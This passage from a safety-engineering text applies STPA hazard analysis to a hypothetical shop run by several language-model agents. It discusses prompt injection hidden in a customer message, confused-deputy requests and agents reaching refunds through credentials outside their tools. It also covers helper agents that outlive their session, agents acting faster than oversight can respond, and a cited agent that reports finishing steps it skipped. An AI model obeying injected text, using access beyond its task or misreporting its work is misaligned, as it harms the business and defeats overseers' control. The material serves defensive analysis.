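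Language models blur the distinction between commands and feedback because they receive both as text. Reid and colleagues describe a "confused deputy" failure, in which an agent without permission for an action asks another agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. An arrow marked "feedback" can therefore work as a command. Leveson and Thomas consider such mislabelling fairly harmless, since a later step examines bad feedback and should find the same problem. But that step only covers channels that appear in the diagram, so the analyst should draw every message channel between agents and consider what would happen if the receiver obeyed the messages sent through it.

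An arrow shows only that the design includes a way to send a command, not that the recipient will carry it out. The person on call has a "stop" arrow to every agent, but the analyst has yet to find out whether an agent stops when it receives that command.

Sometimes it helps to split the box marked "agent" into several controllers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models to carry out hazard analyses. Its controllers include the model, a layer that validates the model's output, a voting mechanism, a gate that controls whether a report is released, and an on-call engineer. Treating the gate as a separate controller allowed the analysis to consider what happens when the gate acts wrongly. One of the hazards it found was a report being emailed with unresolved validation errors. The shop could start with one box per agent, then split a box when the agent's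 safety depends on software around the model, such as code that limits the size of refunds.

### Peers that share a service

Two controllers can also be at the same level, with neither in charge of the other. Leveson and Thomas see a benefit in letting several operators abort an operation without going through a chain of command. But each operator may then assume another has acted, or may undo what another has done.

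*Engineering a Safer World* cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where two parties worked on the same thing, although these areas made up a small part of the activity. It also describes a 2002 collision over southern Germany between two aircraft whose crews received conflicting advice from the onboard collision-avoidance system and the ground controller. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. Both aircraft would have been safe if the crews had followed the same source.

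In the shop, the operations agent and the person on call share the cloud platform. Suppose the person responds to Tuesday's complaints by adding four servers. On its next run, the agent finds more servers than net sales seem to justify and removes the extra ones. Each can see the number of servers but not the other's reason for changing it.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends the control structure to cover collaboration between controllers. Each controller has a model of the process, its collaborators and other controllers. The paper defines nine kinds of interaction to look for, three of which fit agents closely: shared authority over one process, transfer of authority from one controller to another, and changes in the group's membership. The last would cover an agent that starts helper agents partway through a task.

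They also examine combinations of actions. If the support agent and the person on call can each refund a customer or send a replacement, there are four pairs of controller and action. Each either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. When a kettle arrives broken, a refund from the agent or a replacement from the person is fine on its own, but if both happen, the customer gets a free kettle. If each leaves the job to the other, the customer gets nothing. With three controllers and three actions there would be 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so the researchers developed an algorithm to manage the growth.

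Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied the full method to teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it is one case study by the method's developer and a second look at any system may find something new. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a different extension of STPA for coordination among drones. Aircraft crews have clearer roles than most groups of software agents, so the shop should expect to spend more time working out who is responsible for what.

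### The shop's control structure

Leveson and Thomas derive feedback from responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller has to release and reapply the brakes during a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, and wheel speed can supply that. The analyst repeats this for each controller and compares the result with the feedback the design provides. For the shop, the comparison looks like this:

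| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Writes instructions; issues credentials | Accounts | Which actions each credential allows |
| Person on call | Stops agents; overrules them in any service | Alerts about stopped services and reported errors | Unusual refunds, orders and server cuts that went through without an error |
| Coordinator agent | Sends tasks to the other three agents | Their reports | The results recorded in the services |
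| Support agent | Refunds orders | Customers' messages; stock count | The age of the count; recent deliveries |
| Stock agent | Orders from suppliers | Stock count | Recent deliveries; goods already on order |
| Operations agent | Adds and removes servers | Net sales | Number of visitors; speed of the site |
| Warehouse staff | Record deliveries | The goods in front of them | Confirmation that the inventory service saved the update |

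Every row has a gap, partly because the example was built to go wrong. Real designs often have the same weakness. Holthaus observes that software developers usually design the control path thoughtfully but spend much less time, if any, on the feedback path.

Google had a gap much like the one in the second row. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a program that automatically reduced the computing quota of services that seemed not to need it. In 2021, the program received a figure that was too low and scheduled a harmful cut to a critical service's quota. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but no one was told that the cut was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Similarly, the shop's two-week wait for the supplier is useless unless the person on call gets a list of large open orders.

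### How much to draw

The shop's structure has 11 boxes: the seven controllers in the table and four services for payments, inventory, supplier orders and cloud hosting. Messaging is a channel between boxes, so it needs no box. Holthaus says that 10 to 15 boxes are typical for a Google system and that fewer can be enough. The team drew one structure with just four boxes and immediately noticed that one controller lacked the information to make its decisions.

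The road-closure analysis worked at a similar scale. The software took regular snapshots of the reported closures, compared each snapshot with the one before, and sent only the differences to the map. If an instruction to close 25th Street failed to take effect, the next two snapshots would both include the closure, so the comparison would find no difference and the software would never resend the instruction. Klein and colleagues traced this to a missing arrow, since the part that compared snapshots received no feedback about which closures were on the map. No component had failed, and the team could find the flaw from the design documents.

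Software teams more often draw data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between programs. Holthaus shows one with 33 boxes and calls it simple by Google's standards. These diagrams do not distinguish commands from feedback or show which program has authority over which, so they do little to help teams decide where to look for problems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss add that large diagrams are almost always incomplete or out of date.

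Someone has to choose what to leave out of a smaller drawing. Holthaus found the right level of abstraction hard to teach in a two-day workshop, and says the skill takes experience and expert guidance. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting broadly and adding detail in stages, for example by first treating two or three pilots as one "flight crew". With agents, it is reasonable to split a box if two things inside it could act on different information. Drawing all four of the shop's agents as one box would hide the whole of Tuesday's cascade. Separate boxes for three identical copies of the support agent would add little, unless two copies could handle the same customer.

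### Finding the paths that nobody drew

The most serious error at this stage is omitting a path that exists. A control structure shows how the designers expect control to work, but an agent with a general tool such as a command line or a browser can act in ways they did not consider, so its real control actions include everything its credentials permit.

Shared files linked the agents in the AI Village. Reid and colleagues report that agents working for different people in one organisation can also interact through shared documents, calendars and code. They describe agents that run under a service account shared by several people, which makes it hard to tell who authorised an action. A helper agent may also keep working after the agent that started it has shut down, leaving an active controller that nobody has included in a control structure diagram.

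Leveson and Thomas's tips for reviewing a control structure cover vague labels, conflicting responsibilities and missing feedback. With these checks, the analyst can see whether the drawing is consistent and matches the designers' intentions. To find paths missing from the drawing, the analyst also has to compare it with the permissions in the live system. The following procedure is a suggested way to add this comparison to STPA, and it still needs testing on real systems.

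1. List every credential each agent holds or can read, including keys in files, saved logins and accounts it shares with people or other programs.
2. Look up what each credential permits in the service that accepts it. Ignore the agent's list of tools for now. Record every operation that changes something.
3. Check whether any of those operations would expose another credential, create a new one or start another agent. If so, return to the first step with what you found, and continue until nothing new appears.
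4. List every place each agent can write to and every place it reads from, including memory files, logs, mailboxes and totals that a service calculates. Wherever one agent writes and another reads, there is a link.
5. Repeat the exercise from the other end by asking each service who has access to it. This can turn up old scripts and former employees' accounts.
6. For each path that is not in the drawing, either add it or revoke the permission behind it.
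7. Run the agents in a test environment and compare the services' own logs with the drawing.

For the shop, the third step could reveal that the operations agent has a way to issue refunds, even though the shop gave it no refund tool. The agent has a tool that adds and removes servers, and its cloud credential also lets it read the files on them. The website takes payments, so one of those files contains a payments key that can issue refunds. The agent might well read that file while trying to work out why net sales had fallen, and it could then use the key to refund every order.

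The fourth step finds the link behind Tuesday's server cut. If W is the set of places one agent can write to and R is the set of places another reads from, the first can affect the second whenever W and R overlap. The support agent writes refunds to payments, and the operations agent reads net sales from payments:

W(support) ∩ R(operations) = {payments}.

Four agents make 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, which an analyst can check in an afternoon. A company with 100 agents would have 9,900 pairs and would need a program to compare the lists. The comparison finds only direct links, so the analyst still has to follow them from agent to agent to find indirect ones.

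The list of permitted operations can also be long, since a single cloud credential may allow hundreds. Most of them can share one arrow, such as "changes anything on the cloud platform", but operations that spend money, delete data or grant access should have their own arrows. This keeps the diagram simple while still showing accurately what an agent can do.

The shop can remove the path by moving the payments key to a store that the operations agent's credential cannot open. Telling the agent not to read the key leaves the path in place, because an instruction is a control action that the agent may fail to follow. If the shop decides to keep the path, the analyst adds "operations agent issues a refund" to the drawing as a control action and examines it in the next step like any other.

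The drawing also goes out of date. *Engineering a Safer World* uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without the matching changes elsewhere. In 1994, two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, partly because the jets had switched to newer radios whose transmissions the helicopters could not receive. A shop can change its agents in minutes by issuing a key or connecting a new service. Whoever approves such a change should repeat the search for the agents it affects before the new credential goes live.

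## Listing the unsafe control actions

In the third step of STPA, the analyst takes each control action in the drawing and works out when it would lead to a hazard. Very few actions are always unsafe, and Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never have included one in the design. Klein and colleagues ask their workshop audience whether "use butter knife" is safe, and the answer depends on where the knife is going. Each entry on the list therefore names an action and the circumstances that make it dangerous.

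### Five parts and four types

Leveson and Thomas build an entry from five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to at least one hazard. Here is one for the shop:

Support agent (controller) gives (type) a refund (control action) when the shop has the goods to fill the order (context) [H-2].

H-2 is the hazard that the shop has cancelled an order it could have filled. A beginner might have written, "The support agent wrongly refunds customers because it thinks stock is low, which costs the shop sales." This would be hard to turn into a rule or a test. "Wrongly" takes the place of the context without specifying which refunds are wrong. The context has to describe the true state of the shop, whatever the agent believes about it. "Because it thinks stock is low" is a cause, which belongs in the next step. If it stays here, the analyst may never ask whether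 a customer's message could trigger the same refund. The lost sales are an outcome, which the link to H-2 already covers.

There are four types of unsafe control action:

1. The controller does not give the action, and its absence leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the action, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

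Analysts easily overlook missing actions because there is no event to notice. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a search through the four types found a call to the language model that the software never logged. When an action has a quantity or a direction, the analyst also asks whether either could be wrong. For example, an order for kettles can be too large or too small even when the shop needs kettles.

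Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it does give can be wrong in itself, start at the wrong time or end at the wrong time. The proof does not cover the contexts in which a command is unsafe, which the analyst has to supply.

An unsafe control action belongs on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. The supplier might still cancel Tuesday's order for 450 kettles, but STPA is a worst-case analysis, and the shop wants to avoid placing such an order.

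### Two actions worked through

The stock agent's "place supplier order" and the operations agent's "reduce service quota" make good examples because both went wrong on Tuesday. The quota is the number of servers the website may use. The name comes from Google, whose engineers describe the harmful cut of 2021, when the program reduced a quota below what the service needed, as an unsafe control action of the second type.

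| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: Stock agent does not place a supplier order when goods on the shelves and on order will not cover expected sales [H-4] | It must order when they will not cover expected sales |
| Given | UCA-2: Stock agent places a supplier order when goods on the shelves and on order already cover expected sales [H-1] | It must not order when they already do |
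| Given, wrong amount | UCA-3: Stock agent places a supplier order for more units than the shop can expect to sell [H-1] | It must keep each order within expected sales |
| Too late | UCA-4: Stock agent places a supplier order less than 14 days before the shelves run out [H-4] | It must order at least 14 days ahead |
| Out of order | UCA-5: Stock agent places a supplier order before the warehouse staff have recorded the latest delivery [H-1] | It must wait for that record |
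| Too long | UCA-6: Stock agent keeps a repeat order running after the goods stop selling [H-1] | It must end repeat orders when sales stop |
| Not given | UCA-7: Operations agent does not reduce the quota when the website has far more servers than its visitors need [H-5] | It must release servers that visitors do not need |
| Given | UCA-8: Operations agent reduces the quota when the website has no servers to spare [H-3] | It must not reduce the quota then |
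| Given, wrong amount | UCA-9: Operations agent reduces the quota by more servers than the website can spare [H-3] | It must remove only spare servers |
| Too early | UCA-10: Operations agent reduces the quota before the evening's visitors have left [H-3] | It must wait until they have left |
| Too long | UCA-11: Operations agent keeps the quota low after visitors return [H-3] | It must restore the quota when they return |

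Each constraint is the reverse of its unsafe control action, and how to enforce it is decided later. UCA-6 applies only if the supplier accepts repeat orders, since a single order has no duration. Leveson and Thomas advise checking every cell that looks inapplicable, and here the check would reveal a feature of the ordering system that nobody had considered.

Three of the entries link to hazards that were not on the shop's list. Failing to order kettles does not leave the shop in debt to suppliers, cancel anyone's order or slow the website, yet customers could still go without their goods. Leveson and Thomas treat an entry with no matching hazard as a sign that the first step missed one. The analyst therefore adds H-4 (the shop has taken orders it cannot fill on time) and H-5 (the shop pays for far more servers than its visitors need). In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and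 Holthaus (2026) find the same gap when they consider an engineer who returns a service to its previous version although the current one is causing no trouble. None of their four hazards fits, so they propose a fifth, that the service cannot keep up its release schedule.

The constraints can also conflict. If the warehouse staff take a week to record a delivery, a stock agent that waits for them may miss the 14-day deadline. The shop then has to decide which risk it prefers or speed up the record-keeping, so it helps to find the conflict during the analysis. When nobody yet knows the right time limit, Thomas and colleagues write "TBD seconds" and fill in the number later.

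### Forty-eight questions or three million sequences

The shop's control structure lists 10 control actions, counting adding and removing servers separately. The support agent's letters to customers make 11, and the operations agent's unplanned route to refunds makes 12 if the shop keeps it. Checking each of the 12 against the four types of unsafe control action gives 48 questions. Carlucci and colleagues had 7 control actions and so 28 questions, from which they wrote 22 unsafe control actions, with some questions producing two and others none.

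The alternative is to try everything. If agents could call 12 tools in any order, the number of possible sequences of six calls would be

12⁶ = 2,985,984.

Running all the tests at one per second would take nearly 35 days. The true time is longer because each call also has inputs, and an order for 50 kettles and an order for 450 need separate tests.

This comparison favours STPA too much, because one question can cover many contexts. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the example of a train door controller. The train's position, its motion, any emergency and any obstruction in the doorway each have three possible values, and the doors' position has four. The command to open the doors therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 contexts. If all 12 of the shop's actions had as many, the 48 questions would become 15,552. Another variable with three values would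 triple that, so contexts multiply much as sequences do.

Many contexts share an answer, so they can be settled together. For example, three yes-or-no facts about a supplier order give eight contexts: whether the shelves hold enough, whether enough is already on order, and whether the goods are still selling. If the shelves hold enough, ordering is unsafe regardless of the other two facts, which settles four contexts. If the shelves are short but enough is on order, ordering is unsafe in two more. If there is not enough on the shelves or on order, ordering is unsafe when the goods have stopped selling, and failing to order is unsafe when they are still selling. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) also reduces the work by using a separate table of contexts for each control action and considering timing only where it matters.

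A better reason to prefer contexts to sequences is that earlier calls affect the safety of the next one only through the state they leave behind. Many sequences could end with 412 kettles on the shelves and 12 in the records, and a single context covers them all. But this only works if the analyst picks the right variables. If the analyst leaves out "already on order", the analysis will miss Wednesday's repeat order, however carefully the other variables are chosen. A blind test of sequences might still find it.

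In the train example, every variable can also have the value "unknown", which is useful for agents. This value describes the controller's knowledge rather than the train, but Leveson and Thomas allow a context to include the controller's state. The shop could write, "Stock agent places a supplier order when it has no count newer than the last delivery [H-1]."

### Actions that are unsafe in combination

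Some hazards arise from the order in which different agents act. Suppose the warehouse really had held 12 kettles on Tuesday and every record was correct. The stock agent's order for 450 would have included 50 for customers who had already paid. The support agent would then have refunded those 50 customers, because the supplier needs two weeks. Both agents would have followed their instructions, but the shop would have bought 50 kettles for customers it then refunded. If the refunds had come first, the stock agent would have ordered 400 − (12 − 12) = 400. The harm is small because the shop sells almost 50 kettles a day, but it might never sell 50 extra Christmas puddings ordered in late December.

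*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about security: when agents combine many tools, checking that each call is legitimate no longer shows that the whole sequence is safe. STPA can handle such combinations because a context may include previous actions, including another controller's. The analyst attaches the combination to whichever action comes last:

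- Support agent gives a refund when the stock agent has already ordered goods to fill that customer's order [H-1].
- Operations agent reduces the quota when refunds, rather than a fall in visitors, have lowered net sales [H-3].
- Operations agent removes servers when the person on call has just added them to relieve a slow site [H-3].

Turning the first of these into a constraint would make customers wait two weeks for a kettle just because the shop has ordered one. It makes more sense to reduce the supplier order after the refund. The analysis has therefore found a missing control action, because no agent in the drawing can reduce an order and only the person on call could do it by stepping in.

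Twelve actions make 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, but in most pairs the two actions are unrelated. A shortcut is to take one hazard at a time and list only the actions that change the state it describes or a figure used to judge that state. For H-3, too few servers, the four actions are adding servers, removing servers, the support agent's refunds and the on-call person's overrides, which make 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. Refunds are on the list only because they affect net sales, which is used to judge whether there are enough servers. The shortcut therefore depends on the earlier search for shared records to find such links.

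Kopeikin's extension of STPA has the analyst also check each pair for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The supplier order that no agent can reduce is a gap, and the person on call adding servers while the agent removes them is an overlap. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, an MIT thesis, uses the finished list of unsafe control actions to look for conflicts between control systems that may have been developed without coordination. Agents that a company buys from several vendors may also have been developed this way.

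Tuesday's cascade involved three agents, but an analyst can find it by checking pairs of actions, because the stock agent's order leads to the refunds and the refunds lead to the server cut. An analyst who checks only pairs would miss a hazard that needs three actions at once if any two of them are harmless together.

### Shells, browsers and delegation

The analyst can list when a supplier order is unsafe because it is one kind of act. Other control actions cover many kinds. A shell runs any command an agent types, from listing files to erasing a disk. A click in a browser might open a page or buy a car. When one agent delegates a task to another, the instruction can trigger anything the second agent can do.

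Carlucci and colleagues include "execute shell commands" among their seven control actions and give it two entries. The agent might fail to run a command that its task requires, or it might run commands that exceed the task's scope. The second entry is correct but very broad, covering both reading the wrong log file and deleting the company's code. It also doesn't cover commands that are within the task's scope but still do harm.

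One way to get more out of such a tool is to divide it by effect: read, write, delete, spend, grant access and delegate. This is a suggested addition to STPA that still needs testing. For the operations agent's shell, it might produce these entries of the second type:

| Effect | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Read | Operations agent reads customers' addresses when an outside company stores its conversations [H-6] |
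| Write | Operations agent changes the website's settings when the site cannot restart with them [H-3] |
| Delete | Operations agent deletes files from a server when the website still needs them [H-3] |
| Spend | Operations agent refunds an order with the payments key when the shop can fill it [H-2] |
| Grant access | Operations agent opens the order records to the internet when they contain customers' addresses [H-6] |
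| Delegate | Operations agent starts a helper agent that can remove servers when the person on call is adding them [H-3] |

With six effects and four types of unsafe control action, the analyst has 24 questions to answer for one shell. Another new hazard, H-6, is that people with no right to see customers' details can see them. None of the shop's three losses involves privacy, so the analyst has to add a loss as well.

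Sorting actions by effect can miss hazards that arise from a combination of actions. Reading customers' addresses may be fine, and so may posting on a public help forum, but doing the first and then the second could leak the addresses. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) also begins with STPA and expresses the resulting requirements as limits on data flows and sequences of tools. Such limits suit this case better than a list of single effects. The analyst can add the combination to the table as a context: the agent posts a message when its conversation contains customers' addresses.

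An action's label can also hide its later effects. Adding a line to a server's schedule is only a write, but that line may delete a folder every night. In the AI Village, the agent that created an empty file also performed only a write, and the damage came from how other agents interpreted the file. An agent using a browser may not know what a button does until it presses it.

The labels also don't show how serious an action is. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of the order records both count as "delete". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that software can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but filtering cannot reverse an agent's file deletion, sent email or payment. Sending an email counts as "write", as do edits that take seconds to reverse. The analyst should therefore record for each entry whether the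 shop could undo the action and how long that would take.

For delegation, the analyst can start by treating the effects available to the receiving agent as available to the sender too. If the receiving agent can also delegate, the list grows to include the effects available to the agents it delegates to. The coordinator has no refund tool, but it can ask the support agent for refunds, so the list needs an entry such as "Coordinator agent sends a task to refund late orders when the goods are in the warehouse [H-2]".

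### When agents act faster than people can respond

Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards, one of which is an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The public documents they drew on describe monitoring with a 30-minute delay. If the shop had the same delay and its support agent issued a refund every ten seconds, all 50 of Tuesday's refunds would be complete in a little over eight minutes, more than 20 minutes before the alert arrived.

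The entry for this is "Person on call stops the support agent too late, more than X seconds after the first wrong refund [H-2]". If the shop can tolerate five wrong refunds, X is about 50. Nobody on call can reliably notice a problem, understand it and act within 50 seconds, so the constraint has to apply to the agent instead. Carlucci and colleagues propose that the system slow the agent down or hold its outputs until oversight catches up. Their main constraint requires the delay in oversight to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", but a time can't be compared with a speed. A limit on the number of actions an agent can complete before anyone could stop it would be easier to test.

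Carlucci and colleagues left the duration column blank for all seven control actions. This may not be an omission, because Leveson and Thomas show that an analyst can treat "start" and "stop" as separate commands and find the same problems through their timing. But the timing cell for shell commands is also blank, even though a shell command can start a program that keeps running long after the task is over. The study's loss scenarios do include a related problem, in which programs that an agent started keep running after someone shuts the agent down.

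Many software actions last longer than they appear to. Thomas and colleagues point out that engineers usually return a service to an earlier version in stages, for example on 1% of machines, then 10%, then all of them. If they stop too soon, some users still get the faulty version. Similarly, the owner of an agent's temporary credential can leave it in force for months after the job that needed it.

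Stopping an agent quickly can also be unsafe. If the person on call stops the operations agent after it has removed the website's old servers but before it has added the new ones, the site is left with no servers. The table therefore needs an entry for stopping the agent partway through a replacement, alongside the one for stopping it too late.

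## Finding what would cause each unsafe control action

The list of unsafe control actions shows when an action would be dangerous, but not why a controller would take it. In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst explains why by writing loss scenarios. Klein and colleagues illustrate the difference with an engineer on call for a faulty service. "The engineer does not return the service to its previous version when it is producing errors" is an unsafe control action. It becomes a scenario when the analyst adds that two teams share on-call duty and the engineer believes the other team is covering. The company can then fix the confusion over who is on duty.

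### Four places where control can fail

A control loop can go wrong in the controller's decision, in its feedback, on the path that carries the action, or in the controlled process. Leveson and Thomas cover all four in their handbook, and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, turns them into four classes of scenario with fixed wording. Thomas and colleagues apply the classes to the same engineer:

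| Class | What the analyst assumes | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Feedback correctly shows the problem, but the controller still acts unsafely | The engineer sees errors, but no customer has complained, so the engineer thinks users are unaffected |
| Feedback | The problem is real, but the feedback does not show it | Monitoring sends artificial requests that never reach the faulty part |
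| Control path | The controller acts safely, but the process does not receive the action | A freeze on all changes blocks the command |
| Process | The process receives the action but does not respond properly | The previous version needs a database version that no longer exists |

The control path and process classes are easy to forget because they start from a controller that does the right thing. When the unsafe control action is a command the controller should not give, the analyst describes a case where the controller does not give it, but the process receives it anyway or behaves as if it had.

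For each class, the analyst asks what could go wrong, both if a part fails and if every part works. People who know the system often supply the answers. Thomas reports that specialists on a real project answered such a question in under 15 minutes.

Causes that don't involve a component failure are harder to think of. Thomas suggests assuming that a sensor worked and asking what it must have measured. If the Mars Polar Lander's sensors were working when they signalled touchdown in mid-air, they must have detected vibration above a set level. The engineers then need to look for anything that could shake the legs during descent, such as deploying them.

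This also works for the shop. If the inventory service is working and shows 12 kettles, its recorded deliveries minus its recorded sales must equal 12. The analyst can ask the warehouse staff how that could happen with 412 kettles on the shelves. They might mention a delivery that nobody recorded, or one recorded under the code for a different kettle.

### Google's 2021 quota incident

A program called the quota rightsizer made Google's harmful quota cut in 2021. Google's engineers say that calculating each service's actual use is complicated and involves several data collectors and tricky rules for combining their results.

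The usage figure for a critical service was too low, so the rightsizer, working as designed, calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified no one, and the cut caused an outage.

Each class of scenario draws attention to a different part of this story:

| Class | Scenario for the rightsizer | What it would have exposed |
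|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The service is busy, but the usage figure is too low | The wrong figure that started the incident |
| Decision | Other information shows that the service is busy, but the rightsizer cuts its quota anyway | The lack of a check for implausible figures |
| Control path | The rightsizer makes a suitable cut, but it takes effect weeks later, when the service has grown | The long hold, and the need to check a cut again before applying it |
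| Process | The quota system lowers a quota without receiving a cut | Nothing, because the quota system did as instructed |

The missing notice belongs to a separate control loop, where the controller is whoever could have cancelled the cut. The unsafe control action in that loop is "does not cancel a pending cut when the service needs the quota", and one feedback scenario for it is that nobody learns of the cut. An analyst who drew only the rightsizer and the quota system might have counted the hold as a safeguard without noticing that it depended on a person to cancel the cut.

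Google's engineers say that the scenario with the low usage figure quickly stood out when they analysed the rightsizer. Before the analysis, developers had concentrated on the rules for adjusting quotas and understood the feedback less well. The case illustrates the method well but is a weak test of it, because the engineers gave their account already knowing about the outage.

SiliconANGLE (2020) quotes Google's report on a very similar outage in December 2020, which may be the same event. A grace period delayed a quota restriction on the service that handles sign-ins, and automated systems then cut that service's quota. Google had safety checks against unintended changes, but they did not cover the case where one service had a reported load of zero. A decision scenario could have revealed this gap, because the analyst must ask why a program would accept that a service in constant use had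 no load.

### The stock agent's repeat order

The same four classes apply to UCA-2, in which the stock agent places a supplier order when goods on the shelves and on order already cover expected sales. On Wednesday it ordered 400 more kettles when 412 were on the shelves and 450 were already on order.

In a decision scenario, the agent might still have ordered even if its conversation had contained both correct figures. Its instructions might have been to keep 400 spare kettles on the shelves, with no mention of open orders, or it might have taken "450 on order" to mean orders from customers. Thomas also recommends looking for special modes and other inputs. For example, the agent might treat the list of open orders as empty whenever it fails to load, or a supplier might send a message wrongly saying that the earlier order had been cancelled.

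Wednesday's real causes, the unrecorded delivery and the missing list of goods on order, are both feedback scenarios.

In a control path scenario, the supplier receives an unnecessary order even though the agent did not place one. Suppose the agent correctly orders 50 kettles and the supplier's confirmation is slow to arrive. The software that runs the tool may treat the request as failed and send it again, so the supplier receives two orders. An order may also get stuck in a queue during an outage and go out a week later, when the shop no longer needs it.

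In a process scenario, the supplier ships kettles without receiving an order. This could happen if the supplier automatically restocks regular customers and nobody at the shop turned the feature off.

A more capable language model might remove many of the decision scenarios, but it would do nothing about the repeated request or the automatic top-up.

### From one control loop to the next

On Tuesday, one agent's output became another's feedback. The analyst can follow the cascade by asking where each piece of wrong feedback came from:

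| Controller | Feedback | What it did | Where the effect went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agent | Count of 12 kettles | Ordered 450 and reported a shortage | The coordinator, then the support agent |
| Support agent | The shortage report and the same count | Refunded 50 orders | Net sales in the payments service |
| Operations agent | Net sales down by half | Booked four servers instead of eight | A slow site and lower sales |

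An input that explains an unsafe control action may itself be an unsafe control action by another controller. Thomas's rule is to add that input to the list from the third step and analyse it in the same way. For the operations agent's server cut, the analyst traces this back to the refunds, then asks what would cause them and arrives at the stock count.

The stock agent's shortage report is feedback, not a control action, so it would never appear on that list. The analyst has to find it through a feedback scenario for the refunds.

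It is better to write each loop's scenarios once and link them by number than to write out every cascade from beginning to end. Suppose there are four ways for the count to be wrong, four ways for a wrong count to produce a refund, and four ways for a refund to produce a server cut. Writing out every cascade would take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 entries, while linking the scenarios would take 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

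A chain can also return to its starting point, as when the server cut lowered sales, which made the cut appear justified. Once the analyst reaches a controller already in the chain and records that the error can sustain itself, tracing the loop again adds nothing.

### Causes particular to language models

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe six ways in which groups of agents fail, even when one organisation runs them all. The shop examples here are invented:

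| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Other agents build on one agent's unexpected error | The stock agent misreads a sales chart, and the support agent refunds orders because of it |
| Communication failure | Two agents understand a message differently | The stock agent reports kettles "unavailable" for a day, and the support agent takes them to be discontinued |
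| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same model have the same blind spot | Both checking agents approve a bad order |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's claims | The stock agent finds a delivery note but drops its doubts because the others agree there is a shortage |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent does not allow for what others know or will do | The support agent does not warn the operations agent that refunds will lower net sales |
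| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue conflicting goals | The stock agent keeps ordering to avoid empty shelves while a new finance agent delays orders to save cash |

Most of these combine a decision scenario in one loop with a feedback scenario in the next. The analyst also needs to know what might start them, but the evidence on that is uneven.

An agent's uneven competence makes its errors hard to predict. Reid and colleagues write that an agent may do expert work well but fail at a simpler related task; it may, for instance, summarise market trends correctly but misread a graph. They give examples but no error rates. Newer models may have different weak spots, so the shop should test the model it plans to use on the shop's own charts and forms.

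Wording can also change what an agent does. Reid and colleagues mention xAI's chatbot Grok, whose instructions allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok appeared to treat this permission as an order to be politically incorrect. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that safety engineers normally rely on small changes in input producing small changes in output. Large language models do not guarantee this. Even identical input can lead to different actions, because the software usually picks the model's words partly at random.

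Instructions can lose their effect as a conversation grows (Laban and colleagues, 2025, cited by Reid and colleagues). In an example from Bellay and colleagues, an agent ordered to destroy a green building ignores an earlier instruction not to destroy orphanages. For the shop, the lost instruction might be the rule to check open orders before buying.

Agents also tend to accept what other agents tell them, as Barrak's experiment and the AI Village case showed. They sometimes reject errors, so the analyst should treat acceptance as likely but not certain.

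Agreement among several agents can reinforce a mistake. Reid and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree at the expense of accuracy, and warn that it can affect a vote if agents see each other's choices. They also cite Estornell and Liu (2024), in which debates between similar models could settle on the majority view even when it was wrong. Adding more identical agents can strengthen a shared misconception. Mixing models from different companies gives only partial protection, because their errors also overlap.

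Injected text is wording in an email, web page or file that an agent treats as an instruction. For example, a customer's message might include "refund every kettle order" in tiny print. The text arrives as feedback, but the harm comes from the agent's decision to obey it, so it belongs in both classes. Bellay and colleagues report that attackers have made robotic agents misbehave by exploiting how a request is framed. They also cite a theoretical argument that it is impossible to strictly prevent a model from producing prohibited outputs, except in trivial cases.

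Bellay and colleagues compare these weaknesses with the "dirty dozen", a list of 12 common causes of human error. They liken fatigue to a task that needs more context than the agent can process, distraction to input that makes the agent neglect its policies, and complacency to relying on what the model learned in training when newer information is available. Their example for pressure is an agent that completes only the first and last steps of a five-step task but reports finishing all five.

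These comparisons come from a position paper, so they can suggest questions to ask but can't show how often anything happens. Some of them also suggest the wrong remedy. A fresh conversation led the stock agent to order twice, though starting afresh might seem to help an overloaded agent the way rest helps a tired person.

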